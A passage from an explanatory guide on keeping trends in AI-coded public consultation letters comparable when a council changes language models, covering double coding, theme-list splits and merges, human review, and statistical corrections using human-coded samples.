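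A ratio can also go out of date, as the one for Alzheimer's disease did within two years. Under ICD-9, only a definite diagnosis counted as Alzheimer's disease, and coders filed phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's counted. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-9 grew only from 21,397 to 22,725, while those coded as presenile dementia grew from 11,877 to 15,672. The deaths that the two revisions coded differently had become more common. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths and might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999 deaths. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 deaths gives about 35,300, roughly 3,100 too few. Comparing that number with the 1999 count would show a rise, much of it caused by the outdated ratio.

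The town's letters can shift in the same way. The town's ratio was 1.30 in the first round but 42 ÷ 34, or 1.24, in the second. If the council had used the first-round ratio to estimate model A's second-round figure, it would have calculated 42 ÷ 1.30, or about 32%, instead of the actual 34%. It would have put the change under model A at 2 points instead of 4.

CDC, the US public-health agency to which the Center belongs, warns that the national ratios may not suit figures broken down by age, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups. Similarly, older residents may write long letters and younger ones single sentences, and the two models may differ more on one than on the other. If the council wants to publish a trend for each age group, it should double-code and compare each group's responses separately.

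A category can have a ratio of 1.00 even if the switch changed which deaths it includes, since deaths moving in may cancel out deaths moving out. The ratio for all cancers together was 1.0068, although a substantial number of deaths had moved in from pneumonia and others had moved out, some to HIV.

The comparison with health statistics is limited because ICD's rules are published. The statisticians could usually explain a jump by naming the rule that caused it, and they could change a rule they disliked. The ratio for motor-vehicle accidents was 0.8527 because ICD-10 required the certificate to make clear that a motor vehicle was involved. It rose to 0.9754 once the United States decided to count any vehicle accident on a highway or road as a motor-vehicle accident. For model B, the town has only the codebook and the prompt, so its staff have to read the letters on which the models disagree.

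### How far the count depends on the coder

Changing the coder can change the order of themes as well as their size. In March 2025, the Incubator for AI published a second *Consult Evaluation*, separate from the one on disability benefits, about a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided the answers among themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The average F1 score was 0.76. This score is 1 when the model's codes match the reviewers' exactly, and it falls when the model misses themes or adds wrong ones.

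The evaluation gives the counts for one of the six questions in full. (The letters A and B stand for themes here, not models.)

| | Theme A | Theme B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers assigned by Consult | 318 | 277 |
| Removed by reviewers | 84 | 18 |
| Added by reviewers | 16 | 70 |
| Answers after review | 250 | 329 |

Theme A led by 41 answers before the review and trailed by 79 after it. The Incubator calls the effect on rankings minimal because no theme on this question moved more than one place. That is reasonable if policy staff will read the whole list. But a press release about residents' main concern would have named a different theme after the review. A council that published Consult's counts one year and the reviewed counts the next would have announced that the public had changed its priorities.

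This compares a model with people who saw its codes, so it does not measure what happens when one model replaces another. The reviewers may also have accepted some codes they wouldn't have chosen themselves, in which case 60% overstates how often they would have agreed with Consult independently. But people also disagree with one another. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to only 62% of answers, and the F1 score between them was 0.81.

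The German study does compare models, and it uses the kind of data the town has. Members of a survey panel were asked every year from 2014 to 2020 why they took part. Von der Heyde and colleagues had each model put each answer into one of 22 categories, then compared the results with two survey researchers' codes. All three models came close to the human shares for common, easily recognised reasons such as payment, interest and fun. They diverged on other reasons, with Mistral NeMo putting far too many answers into "tell opinion" and Llama 3.2 tending to put too few there. If Mistral had replaced Llama between two years, panel members would have seemed to grow keener to give their opinions.

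By contrast, *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (Akinde, Akinde and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between models' totals. It asked four models to pick one of six emotions for each of 293 survey answers that students at one university wrote in 2021. The models' totals for any emotion differed by at most 4 answers, or 1.4 percentage points, and each model chose anger for 46 answers.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because the study compares totals, and two models can each find 46 angry answers without choosing the same 46. No person had coded the answers, so the agreement cannot show that any model was right. The 2019 results are also inconsistent. The study reports a sample of 142 answers, with each model choosing one emotion per answer, yet each model's counts add up to 262. These figures do not give an organiser good reason to skip double coding.

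Two other studies found wide disagreement between models. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models coded text for six features of group behaviour, such as people singing in time. On all six, the models agreed with each other less than the human coders did. Perplexity's Sonar agreed least with the rest, although a related model, Sonar Pro, was one of the four with nearly identical totals in the student survey. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that the choice of model determined the result in 90% of annotations. Versions from the same company also differed significantly for Anthropic and Google, but not for OpenAI. Each model in that test annotated only 20 items, so the percentage is rough, but the findings still give an organiser reason to double-code after an update as well as after a change of supplier.

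Much of this variation seems to come from what the text says and how clearly the codebook deals with it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 14 coding tasks from published political science, with 100 texts in each. They coded all the texts themselves and had 13 models do the same from identical codebooks. All but the oldest model agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

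The models also tended to disagree with each other about the same texts that divided the researchers. Two models picked at random would have given different codes about 8% of the time where all three researchers agreed, and about 25% of the time where they were split. Unlike a professional coding team, the researchers hadn't trained together or discussed difficult cases, so the study probably understates how well people can do. Its texts were also political documents and similar material, not letters to a council.

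Still, it suggests that the town could use its 300 disputed letters to clarify the codebook. Many probably raise a question that the codebook leaves open, such as whether a child cycling alone counts as safety. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook to add clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also improved, but two small ones got worse with the longer instructions. If the town changes its codebook, it must run both models on both rounds again, because codes from the old and new wording are not comparable.

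Some letters will remain ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range whose low end excludes all ambiguous texts from the category and whose high end includes them. They use disagreement between models to help find such texts and have people check a random sample. The town can do a rough version with its two models alone. Suppose both models code 540 first-round letters as "safety" and disagree on another 300, while in the second round they both code 620 as "safety" and disagree on 280.

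| | Round one | Round two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models assign "safety" | 27% | 31% | +4 |
| At least one model assigns it | 42% | 45% | +3 |

The share of letters about safety in the first round could be anywhere from 27% to 42%. But the rise between rounds is 3 or 4 points whether the council reads the theme strictly or generously, as long as it reads both rounds the same way.

### Errors that both models make

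Double coding shows how much two models differ, but not which is right. Model B's extra 9 points may come from letters that model A missed or from letters to which model B wrongly assigned the theme. Reading the disputed letters helps, but both models left the theme off another 1,160 letters in the first round, and the comparison gives no reason to read those.

Von der Heyde and colleagues found errors that their models shared. All three models did very badly on the categories for answers that gave no reason or fitted nowhere else. Human coders placed "Other" among the five most common categories, but every model used it far too seldom. Comparing the models with one another would have made that low share look reliable. GPT-4o did much better on these categories after further training on 4,048 human-coded examples, so the answers were not impossible to code. Akinde and colleagues also suspect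 a shared error. All four of their models found love more often than joy, perhaps because they had learned from social media, where "I love this class!" expresses enthusiasm.

An error shared by both models distorts the trend more seriously if it grows between rounds. If both models miss one safety letter in five in each round, a real rise of 5 points will appear as 4, which is too low but in the right direction. But suppose a cyclist dies at Mill Lane shortly before the second round, and 100 residents write only "Remember Mill Lane". Everyone in the town will understand that these letters are about safety. If both models fail to code them that way, they will leave 5% of the letters out of the safety count, and the table will show a rise of 3 or 4 points when the real one is 8 or 9. Only people who code a sample of letters without seeing the models' answers can detect this error and provide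 a basis for correcting the trend.

### When only the new model is available

If the provider has retired model A, the town can still have model B code the first-round letters and compare the two rounds using model B's coding. The change is then 42 − 39, or 3 points. The model effect in the first round is 9 points, the difference between model B's 39% and model A's stored 30%.

If the council has deleted the first-round letters but can still use model A, it can run that model on the new letters instead.

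| What the town can still run | Figures it has | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Both models on both rounds | 30, 39, 34, 42 | Change of 3 to 4, model effect of 8 to 9 |
| Only model B | 30, 39, 42 | Change of 3, model effect of 9 in round one |
| Only model A, on the new letters | 30, 34, 42 | Change of 4, model effect of 8 in round two |
| Neither | 30, 42 | A difference of 12 that it cannot split |

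Recoding with model B alone is usually good enough for a council that mainly wants a trend. It takes one run of 2,000 letters, or three if the council wants to measure how much the model's coding varies between runs. But the council can't then check whether model A would show the same trend or, for example, a fall where model B shows a rise.

The council has to recode from the stored letters, using the same codebook and prompt for both rounds. It should not set model A's old codes beside model B's new ones and adjust them with a ratio from another consultation. It also should not change the prompt until model B reproduces the old 30%. Model B could reach that total by coding a different set of letters, and the same prompt might then miss a kind of letter that became more common in the second round.

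## Carrying a list of themes from one round to the next

Double coding works because both models use the same list of themes. Many organisers also have the model write the list, and a new model may write a different one. Suppose model A wrote the town's first list, which included "traffic", and the theme turned up in 25% of the first-round letters. In the second round, model B writes its own list and assigns "traffic" to only 19% of letters and a new theme, "school-run traffic", to 8%. The council could easily announce that residents worry less about traffic and have started to worry about the school run, even if they wrote much the same things in both years.

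Lists of themes are harder to compare than codes because a theme on one list may have no counterpart on the other. The new model may have split an old theme, merged it with another, renamed it or left it out.

### How much the lists differ

In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same instructions and the same interviews from one organisation. For each of six subjects, every model read 15 interviews and wrote a codebook. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 themes per codebook and DeepSeek's v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate themes for working hours, causes of workload, protected time, stress, and whether the pace was sustainable. GPT-4.1 had three themes: intensity, setting priorities, and switching between tasks. If the organisation had changed from GPT-4.1 to Opus between rounds, stress would have looked like a new concern.

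A longer list of themes does not mean that people raised more subjects, or that the list covers more of what they said. Using its own lists, DeepSeek assigned at least one code to 66% of passages, while Opus reached 74% with about three fewer themes on average. No human coded the interviews, so the study can't show which model's lists were better.

Each model wrote only one codebook per subject, so chance may explain some of the differences. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports results from running three models six times each on a single therapy transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced six recurring themes, GPT-4o five and Claude 3.5 Sonnet four. Gemini's recurring themes were only 50% to 83% consistent across its runs. A town should therefore have the model propose themes several times before treating a missing theme as a finding.

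People and models also group answers differently. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, the study of European PhD students, people and GPT-5.4 each coded the same 903 answers to six questions and grouped the codes into themes. The researchers compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which depends only on which answers a coder puts together, not on the groups' names.

Suppose model A files three letters under "traffic" and three under "shops". Model B does the same but moves one traffic letter to "school-run traffic". Six letters make 15 pairs. Model A puts 6 of these pairs together, and model B puts 4 of the same 6 together. If the models had sorted the letters at random into groups of the same sizes, they would have shared 6 × 4 ÷ 15 = 1.6 pairs on average. The formula sets the maximum at 5, the average of 6 and 4.

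adjusted Rand index = (shared pairs − pairs expected by chance) ÷ (maximum − pairs expected by chance) = (4 − 1.6) ÷ (5 − 1.6) = 0.71

Splitting one theme lowers the index from 1 to 0.71, although neither model has misread a letter. If model B had only renamed "traffic" as "congestion", the index would have stayed at 1.

In the study, answers could have several codes, so the researchers converted the codes into a record of which answers had been assigned together before calculating the index. The index averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes. These averages give every question equal weight, and agreement on codes was highest for the question with the fewest answers. Weighting by the number of answers lowers the averages to about 0.56 and 0.48. For the question on improving doctoral students' finances, the index was only 0.35 for codes and 0.31 for themes.

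Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed any better. Its other two figures, 0.68 for people and 0.76 for the model, compare each coder's themes with their own codes. They don't measure how much a coder's results would vary on a second attempt.

A council also can't tell from an index of 0.54 whether the lists differ because of a harmless split or a missed concern. Staff have to compare the lists theme by theme to find out.

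### Testing a theme that looks new

The town can do this in five steps:

1. Code both rounds with the old list, as in the previous section. This gives a trend for every theme that the town already had.
2. Have the new model propose themes for each round separately, several times, without seeing the old list. If it proposes "school-run traffic" for the first-round letters too, the subject was there all along.
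3. Apply each apparently new theme to the old letters, using the same model and definition as for the new ones.
4. Record in a table which themes the new model has split, merged, renamed, dropped or added.
5. Keep a residual category, "Other", for relevant points that fit no theme, and have people read the letters in it.

The definition in step 3 needs examples from both rounds. If model B wrote it from the second-round letters alone, the definition might mention a traffic scheme outside the primary school that only began that year. The model could then miss an older letter complaining about "parents double-parked at 8.45", and the theme would look newer than it is.

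For "school-run traffic", the town gets these results, with model B doing all the coding:

| | Round one | Round two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list: "traffic" | 25% | 26% | +1 |
| New list: "traffic" | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| New list: "school-run traffic" | 7% | 8% | +1 |
| New list: at least one of the two | 25% | 26% | +1 |

The school run already appeared in 7% of the first-round letters. Staff look up those 140 letters and find that nearly all had "traffic" under the old list, so model B has split the old theme. The rise from 7% to 8% would be within the margin of error of about 1.6 points even if the letters were random samples of this size. The fall in "traffic" from 25% to 19% came entirely from comparing the old list in one year with the new list in the next.

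The last row counts each letter once, since 20 second-round letters mention both the school run and other traffic.

A theme that is actually new fits mostly second-round letters. Suppose model B also proposes "bus diversion", which fits 120 letters from the second round but only 4 from the first. The bus company announced the diversion between the rounds, so the council can report this as a new concern.

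The procedure assumes that a model can work with a list it did not write, and Tamme and colleagues offer some support for this. They had the other seven models code the interviews with their own lists and with Opus's. Five of the seven were slightly more consistent from run to run with Opus's list. But different models using that list agreed less with one another (about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than each did with itself across runs (0.78 to 0.91). The same model must therefore code both rounds.

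A town should be able to afford to code its old letters again. In the same study, one run over 1,000 passages, almost all of 80 words or fewer, cost between $0.54 and $8.96 depending on the model. Letters may be longer, but coding 4,000 of them should still cost far less than the staff time to check the results.

### The table of splits and merges

Official statisticians call such a table a correspondence. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require one between successive versions of an international classification. The town's table might look like this, with model B again coding both rounds. Each percentage is the share of letters with at least one of the row's themes.

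| Old list | New list | What happened | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | Same | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic | Traffic; school-run traffic | Split | 25% | 26% |
| Local shops; deliveries | Trade | Merged | 23% | 21% |
| Air quality | Pollution | Renamed | 12% | 11% |
| Emergency access | None | Dropped | 5% | 5% |
| None | Bus diversion | New | Under 1% | 6% |

Residents mentioned emergency access as often as before, so the town should keep the theme even though model B did not propose it. Separating the school run from "traffic" also affects the ranking. On the new list, "traffic" falls behind "trade" in the second round, with 19% against 21%, but it is still ahead if the school run is included.

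Staff should match themes by comparing the letters assigned to each one. *Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts, suggests aligning models' themes with people's by comparing the excerpts that support them. If "air quality" covers 240 first-round letters, "pollution" covers 235, and 220 of these are the same, the town has one theme with two names. Two different themes can also share a name. For example, "access" may mean wheelchair access on one list and residents' access by car on the other.

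Sometimes several new themes replace several old ones but don't clearly correspond to them. If "parking" and "permits" become "parking costs" and "parking spaces", the council can compare the share of letters in each round that mention any of these themes, but it can't track the separate themes over time unless it codes both rounds with one of the two lists.

### Reading the letters under "Other"

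A growing "Other" category is often the first sign that a list of themes is out of date. If "Other" rises from 3% of letters to 7%, staff should read all 140 second-round letters in it and look for recurring subjects. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used this method on students' survey answers. When several models repeatedly assigned answers to "Other", the researchers took this as evidence of a missing category. They added codes, such as one for students who try a problem themselves before asking for help, and froze the codebook before the full run.

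This check can easily miss new concerns. If a letter complains about both traffic and the bus diversion, the model may assign only "traffic". The prompt should therefore require the model to add "Other" whenever part of a letter fits no theme, even if another part does. Models may still use "Other" too rarely, as all three did on the German survey answers in the previous section.

Staff should also check letters with no code. In the study by Tamme and colleagues, models using their own lists left about a quarter to two-fifths of passages uncoded, some because they contained nothing relevant and others because the model failed to return an answer. The UN Statistics Division advises against putting vague answers in a residual category. The town can label them "unclear" instead, so that a rise in "Other" means more unlisted subjects rather than more illegible letters.

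### Locked list, fresh list or fixed core

With a locked list, the town uses the same themes every year. The trend is easy to follow, but the 120 letters about the bus diversion would end up under "Other" or, worse, "traffic". If the town drew up a fresh list each year, it would find the diversion but could no longer follow the trend.

Political scientists met this problem when they traced the issues before the US Congress since 1947. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson (2000) warn that most archives only look comparable over time, because the people who maintain them keep "improving" the categories. They spent more than two years reading footnotes to federal budgets to undo such changes. For congressional hearings, they built their own list and revised it as they coded. After about 10,000 hearings the list needed few further changes, and they then used it to code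 back to 1947.

The Comparative Agendas Project has since changed its list of topics, but it recodes old records when it does. In 2019, it eliminated one subtopic and recoded every observation in it (*US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates*, 2019).

For a town, the sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core of themes and add new ones to it. Locking the list would be too strict, and starting again would be wasteful.

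The core of the list contains the themes the council wants to track over time, and their definitions stay the same. The town records the date of each addition and applies the new theme to all the earlier rounds it has stored.

When a theme is split, the new theme can become a subtheme of the original. If "school-run traffic" is placed under "traffic", the series for "traffic" continues from one round to the next. Baumgartner and colleagues did something similar with military health care, giving it its own category so that users could count it as either defence or health.

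The prompt can support this arrangement by instructing the model to reuse existing codes where it can and to mark any others "NEW:", as in *LOGOS* (2025), a system for developing codebooks. This makes additions easy to find, but it also makes the model more likely to force a new concern into an old theme, so the town still needs the unprompted lists from step 2.

Adding a theme can also change the counts for the core themes. Once "school-run traffic" is on the list, the model may stop assigning "traffic" to the same letters. The town should code the core themes first, then the additions in a separate run. It also needs a rule for adding themes, such as requiring each one to fit at least 2% of letters in any round, or the list will grow every year.

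### Whether human sign-off makes the change harmless

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* that a change of model matters little if people control the labels. Claude 3 Sonnet suggested labels for 9,608 short exchanges from conversations between American schoolteachers and an AI platform, and the researchers merged and edited the labels into a preliminary codebook. They then switched to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which applied the codebook to another 11,539 exchanges. In their view, the switch changed which model proposed a label, but people still decided whether to keep it.

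This is a reasonable defence of a codebook that people build once and then test. Liu and colleagues tested theirs by having three trained coders apply it to 2,560 new messages. But they report no comparison of the two models on the same exchanges, and the task changed along with the model, from suggesting labels freely to choosing from a list. The study therefore can't show how much difference changing the model made, or how much of that difference the researchers' control removed.

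Liu and colleagues' argument also does not cover the town's case. They accept that a study has no such protection if the model's output is itself the finding. Model B's 42% for safety is such a finding when a council publishes it, even if people approved every theme on the list.

Reviewers who approve a model's proposed themes may also not notice what it omits, because they start from its list. The three coders had to add five codes that the earlier phases had not produced, including classroom management and school district finance. Some of these may reflect new uses of the platform, since the messages they coded came from a later period. Applying the five codes to the earlier exchanges would help to show which reflect new uses and which the earlier phases missed.

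*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested the influence of a model's list more directly. GPT-4 proposed 22 topics from four interviews about AI policy in India. Two policy experts saw this list, mostly grouped or removed topics, and agreed on 12. Two others worked without the list and agreed on 27. All four then settled on a joint list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in the model's list in any form, including civil society advocacy, which applied to 16.4% of the interview material.

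There were only four experts, and each read assigned material, so some of the gap between 12 and 27 may come from differences between the people or the interviews. But the result suggests that sign-off can itself make rounds hard to compare. If staff wrote the list one year and edited a model's list the next, half the themes could disappear even if the letters hadn't changed.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a larger experiment, found a similar pull when 410 crowdworkers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. In the PhD survey, the human coders saw GPT-5.4's results after finishing their own, and all of them said the results reflected their categories, even for the question on finances, where the index for themes was 0.31. The model's themes may have been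 sensible, but sensible themes can still break a trend if they differ from the previous round's.

This evidence makes one official claim look overstated. The UK government has evaluated CAT, a consultation tool that uses several models together to generate themes. Computer Weekly quotes the evaluation as claiming that, with human review, the probability of finding all the true main themes "approaches 100%". Several models should miss fewer themes than one model would, but reviewers can only add the themes still missing if they know what is in the answers. In the Scottish evaluation of Consult, where reviewers used "Other" heavily, detecting missing themes was among the areas for improvement, according to the Digital Government Hub.

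The town's reviewers can protect themselves by reading letters before they see the model's list. *TACT* (2026), a procedure for analysing interviews and similar material, has people code a sample before they see any AI output, for the same reason. A theme that occurs in 2% of letters has a 36% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50 letters, but less than a 2% chance of being absent from a sample of 200. Two staff members could each read the same 200 letters from each round and list the themes they find. Any theme on their lists but not the model's then goes through the same test as "school-run traffic". The model applies it to both rounds, and staff check whether the subject is new or the old list missed it.

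## Correcting the trend with a human-coded sample

Even with a settled list of themes and both models' codes for every letter, the council does not know how often model B codes safety correctly. Both models' codes show a rise of 3 or 4 points, but the models may make the same mistakes. To check, the council needs to draw letters at random from each round, have people code them without seeing the model's codes, and use the differences to correct the model's figures.

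Adding more models would help much less. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with human ones on statements about migrants. When three models voted on each statement, the vote produced 1,112 errors. All three models were wrong in 743 of these, about two-thirds. When any two models were wrong about the same statement, they chose the same wrong label nearly half the time.

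### How coding errors distort a trend

A model can miss a letter about safety, or it can add the theme to a letter about something else. Sensitivity is the share of safety letters that the model finds. Specificity is the share of all other letters that it correctly leaves without the theme. The "true" share here means the share that careful people would find by applying the codebook. A standard formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also applies to models that grade other models' answers, connects these to the model's figure:

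coded share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose 33% of the first-round letters are about safety. Model B codes 94% of them as safety, and wrongly codes 12% of the others the same way. It therefore codes 39% of all first-round letters as safety (0.94 × 33% + 0.12 × 67%).

If both rates stay the same in the second round, subtracting one round's formula from the other's gives:

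coded change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × real change

For model B, the factor is 0.94 + 0.88 − 1, or 0.82, so a real rise of 5 points would appear as 4.1. With a model that has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the same rise would appear as only 3 points. Constant errors make a change look smaller than it is, but they don't reverse it unless the model does worse than chance.

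Sensitivity and specificity may change even if the town pins the model snapshot. Suppose model B misses 20 letters about the cyclist's death that say only "Remember Mill Lane", which lowers its sensitivity to 92%. Fewer residents write the kind of letter to which model B wrongly adds the theme, so its specificity rises to 89%. If the true share is now 38%, the coded share is 0.92 × 38% + 0.11 × 62%, or about 42%. The coded share has then risen by 3 points, while the true share has risen by 5. Roughly one of the two missing points would have been lost even if the error rates had stayed constant, and the other is lost because they changed.

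The German speeches show the same problem over a much longer period. On the broad categories, GPT-5 had an average F1 score of 0.71 on the study's original test set, but 0.58 on speeches from the 1860s to the 1950s. The models too often coded the oldest speeches as taking no position on migrants. Human coders also agreed with each other less on the older texts. A town's vocabulary changes far less in a year than a parliament's does in a century, but one local event can change it enough to affect the coding of a theme.

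For rare themes, wrong additions can outnumber correct codes. Only 4 first-round letters, or 0.2%, mentioned the bus diversion. A model with a specificity of 99% would wrongly add the theme to about 20 others, raising the reported share to about 1.2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a platform where one item in a thousand breaks the rules. If the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless.

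### Why old error rates may not fit a new round

If the council knew both error rates, it could solve the formula for the true share. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Measuring the rates once and using them in every later round assumes that they stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reuses rates in a similar way within a single study. It measures GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, then uses those rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the same rates throughout the larger set.

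That assumption is much harder to defend in a repeated consultation. If the town applied its first-round rates to the second round, it would calculate (0.42 + 0.88 − 1) ÷ 0.82, or about 37%. The estimated rise would be about 4 points instead of 5, because the calculation does not account for the Mill Lane letters.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the model is weak. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If that divisor is only 0.2, a 1-point error in the coded share becomes a 5-point error in the corrected share.

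Overall error rates can also hide errors that are concentrated in particular texts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined models that label online conversations and found that their labels were biased on comments addressing someone as "you". Agreement with human labels did not reveal the bias, and correcting for the measured error rates did not remove it. The paper recommends basing the reported result on human labels.

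The town should have people code a sample of letters from each of its own rounds. A human-coded sample from another consultation would not be a safe substitute. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) rejects a similar shortcut because there was no evidence that the model made the same errors in both places.

### Correcting each round with its own sample

With a simple random sample from each round, the council can correct model B's figures without calculating sensitivity or specificity:

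corrected share = model's share of all letters + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

A code is 1 if the coder assigns the theme and 0 if not. The difference is therefore +1 when the model misses a safety letter, −1 when it adds the theme wrongly, and 0 when the model and the person agree. Suppose people code 400 letters from each round:

| In the sample of 400 letters | Round one | Round two |
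|---|---|---|
| People assign "safety" | 132 | 152 |
| Model B assigns "safety" | 156 | 168 |
| Model B adds it wrongly | 32 | 28 |
| Model B misses it | 8 | 12 |
| Human total minus model total | −24 | −16 |
| Correction | −6 points | −4 points |

The council adds these corrections to the model's shares for all 2,000 letters in each round:

- Round one: 39% − 6 = 33%
- Round two: 42% − 4 = 38%
- Change: 38 − 33 = 5 points

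In this example, the model's share in each sample happens to equal its share of all the letters. The two shares usually differ a little, and the formula accounts for the difference.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023. Design-based supervised learning, from the same year, extends the idea. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write both methods in the same way. Every letter starts with a predicted code, and each letter in the human-coded sample also gets a correction:

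adjusted code = predicted code + (human code − predicted code) ÷ probability of selection

The corrected share is the average of the adjusted codes over all letters. In the town, each letter had a one-in-five chance of selection, so each correction counts five times. Prediction-powered inference can use the model's own code as the predicted code, which gives the calculation above.

Design-based supervised learning first uses the human-coded letters to improve the predictions. Suppose people reject half of model B's safety codes on very short letters. A very short letter that model B codes as "safety" would then start with a predicted code of about 0.5 instead of 1. To avoid overfitting, each letter's prediction has to be calculated without that letter's human code.

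Neither method needs an accurate model. A poor model makes the result less precise, but the corrected result still matches human coding on average. The models can also differ between rounds. If model A originally found safety in 30% of the first-round letters and people find it in 33%, the correction is about +3 points, and the council can compare model A's corrected 33% with model B's corrected 38%.

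A council that changed models without an overlap run can therefore still recover its trend if it kept the letters and the original codes. It doesn't have to run either model again, but it would need double coding to learn how much of the published 12-point rise came from the change of model.

### How many letters people need to code

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Here it depends on how often the people and the model disagree, which is on 40 of the 400 letters in each round, or 10%. The variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964, in round one and 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984, in round two. For the change between rounds, this gives:

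standard error = √(0.0964 ÷ 400 + 0.0984 ÷ 400) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

If the council ignored the model and used only the 800 human codes, it would get:

standard error = √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 400 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 400) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. With both the model's codes and the human codes, the estimated rise of 5 points has a margin of 4.3 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 9.3 points. With the human codes alone, the margin is 6.6 points, so the council could not rule out a fall.

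These figures treat the 400 letters as a sample from an unlimited supply. Because people have read a fifth of all the letters, the council can multiply each standard error by √(1 − 400 ÷ 2,000), or 0.89. This finite-population correction lowers the standard errors to 2.0 and 3.0 points. It is valid only for a claim about what these respondents wrote.

Smaller changes need much larger samples. For a disagreement rate of 10%, the number of letters at which the margin equals the change is roughly:

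letters per round = 2 × 0.10 × (1.96 ÷ change)²

| Change to detect | Letters per round, by the formula | With 2,000 letters in the round | Using human codes alone, with 2,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 270 | 520 |
| 4 points | 480 | 390 | 710 |
| 3 points | 850 | 600 | 990 |
| 2 points | 1,920 | 980 | 1,370 |

The last two columns include the finite-population correction. These sample sizes are minimums, because a real change of exactly the target size would still fall within the margin of error about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the number from the formula has to double. At one minute per letter, one person would need a little over 13 hours to code 400 letters from each round. Detecting a change of 2 points would mean reading about half of all the letters residents sent, which few towns will find worthwhile.

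The model reduces the work only if it agrees with people often enough. For a theme that appears in a third of the letters, the simple correction is more precise than human codes alone if people and the model disagree on fewer than about 22% of letters. For a theme that appears in 5% of the letters, the limit is about 5%.

A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, reduces this risk by giving a weak model less weight:

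corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (model's share of all letters − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. In the town, the best weight is about 0.8, but it would lower the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.1 points. The refinement is more useful for themes that the model codes badly.

The same 400 letters can be used for every theme if people apply the whole codebook to them. But if there are 20 themes and none has really changed, on average one will still appear to have changed at the 95% level. The council should therefore decide which trends matter most before it sees the results.

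A town should also fix the sample size in advance. If staff keep coding until the rise looks convincing, the usual margin of error no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that remains valid whenever organisers stop. It also directs coders to the answers whose human codes are hardest to predict. On a set of judgements about chatbot replies, it needed about 870 human labels to produce a range 10 points wide, while the next best method needed about 1,100. An organiser with a statistician could save some coding this way, but a fixed random sample is much simpler for a town.

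### Drawing the sample

For the correction to work, the council must know each letter's chance of entering the sample, and that chance must be above zero in both rounds. The easiest way is to number the letters, have a computer pick 400 at random, and record the seed. Staff shouldn't replace a long or illegible letter with an easier one. If they leave out letters in Polish because no coder reads Polish, the sample cannot show how well the model coded those letters.

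Letters need not all have the same chance of being sampled, but the council has to allow for any differences. Models A and B disagreed on 300 first-round letters, and staff may want people to read a larger share of these. Suppose they draw 150 of them and 250 of the other 1,700. Model B's wrong additions outnumber its misses by 43 among the disputed letters in the sample and by 5 among the rest. A plain average, which ignores the unequal chances, gives a correction of −48 ÷ 400, or −12 points, and the share falls to 27%.

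That is far too low, because the sample contains too many disputed letters. Each disputed letter in the sample represents 2 letters in the round, while each of the others represents 6.8. The weighted total is 43 × 2 + 5 × 6.8, or 120 letters out of 2,000, so the right correction is −6 points. If staff forgot the weights in round one and drew a simple random sample in round two, they would report a rise from 27% to 38%, and the faulty correction would have added a 6-point error to the trend.

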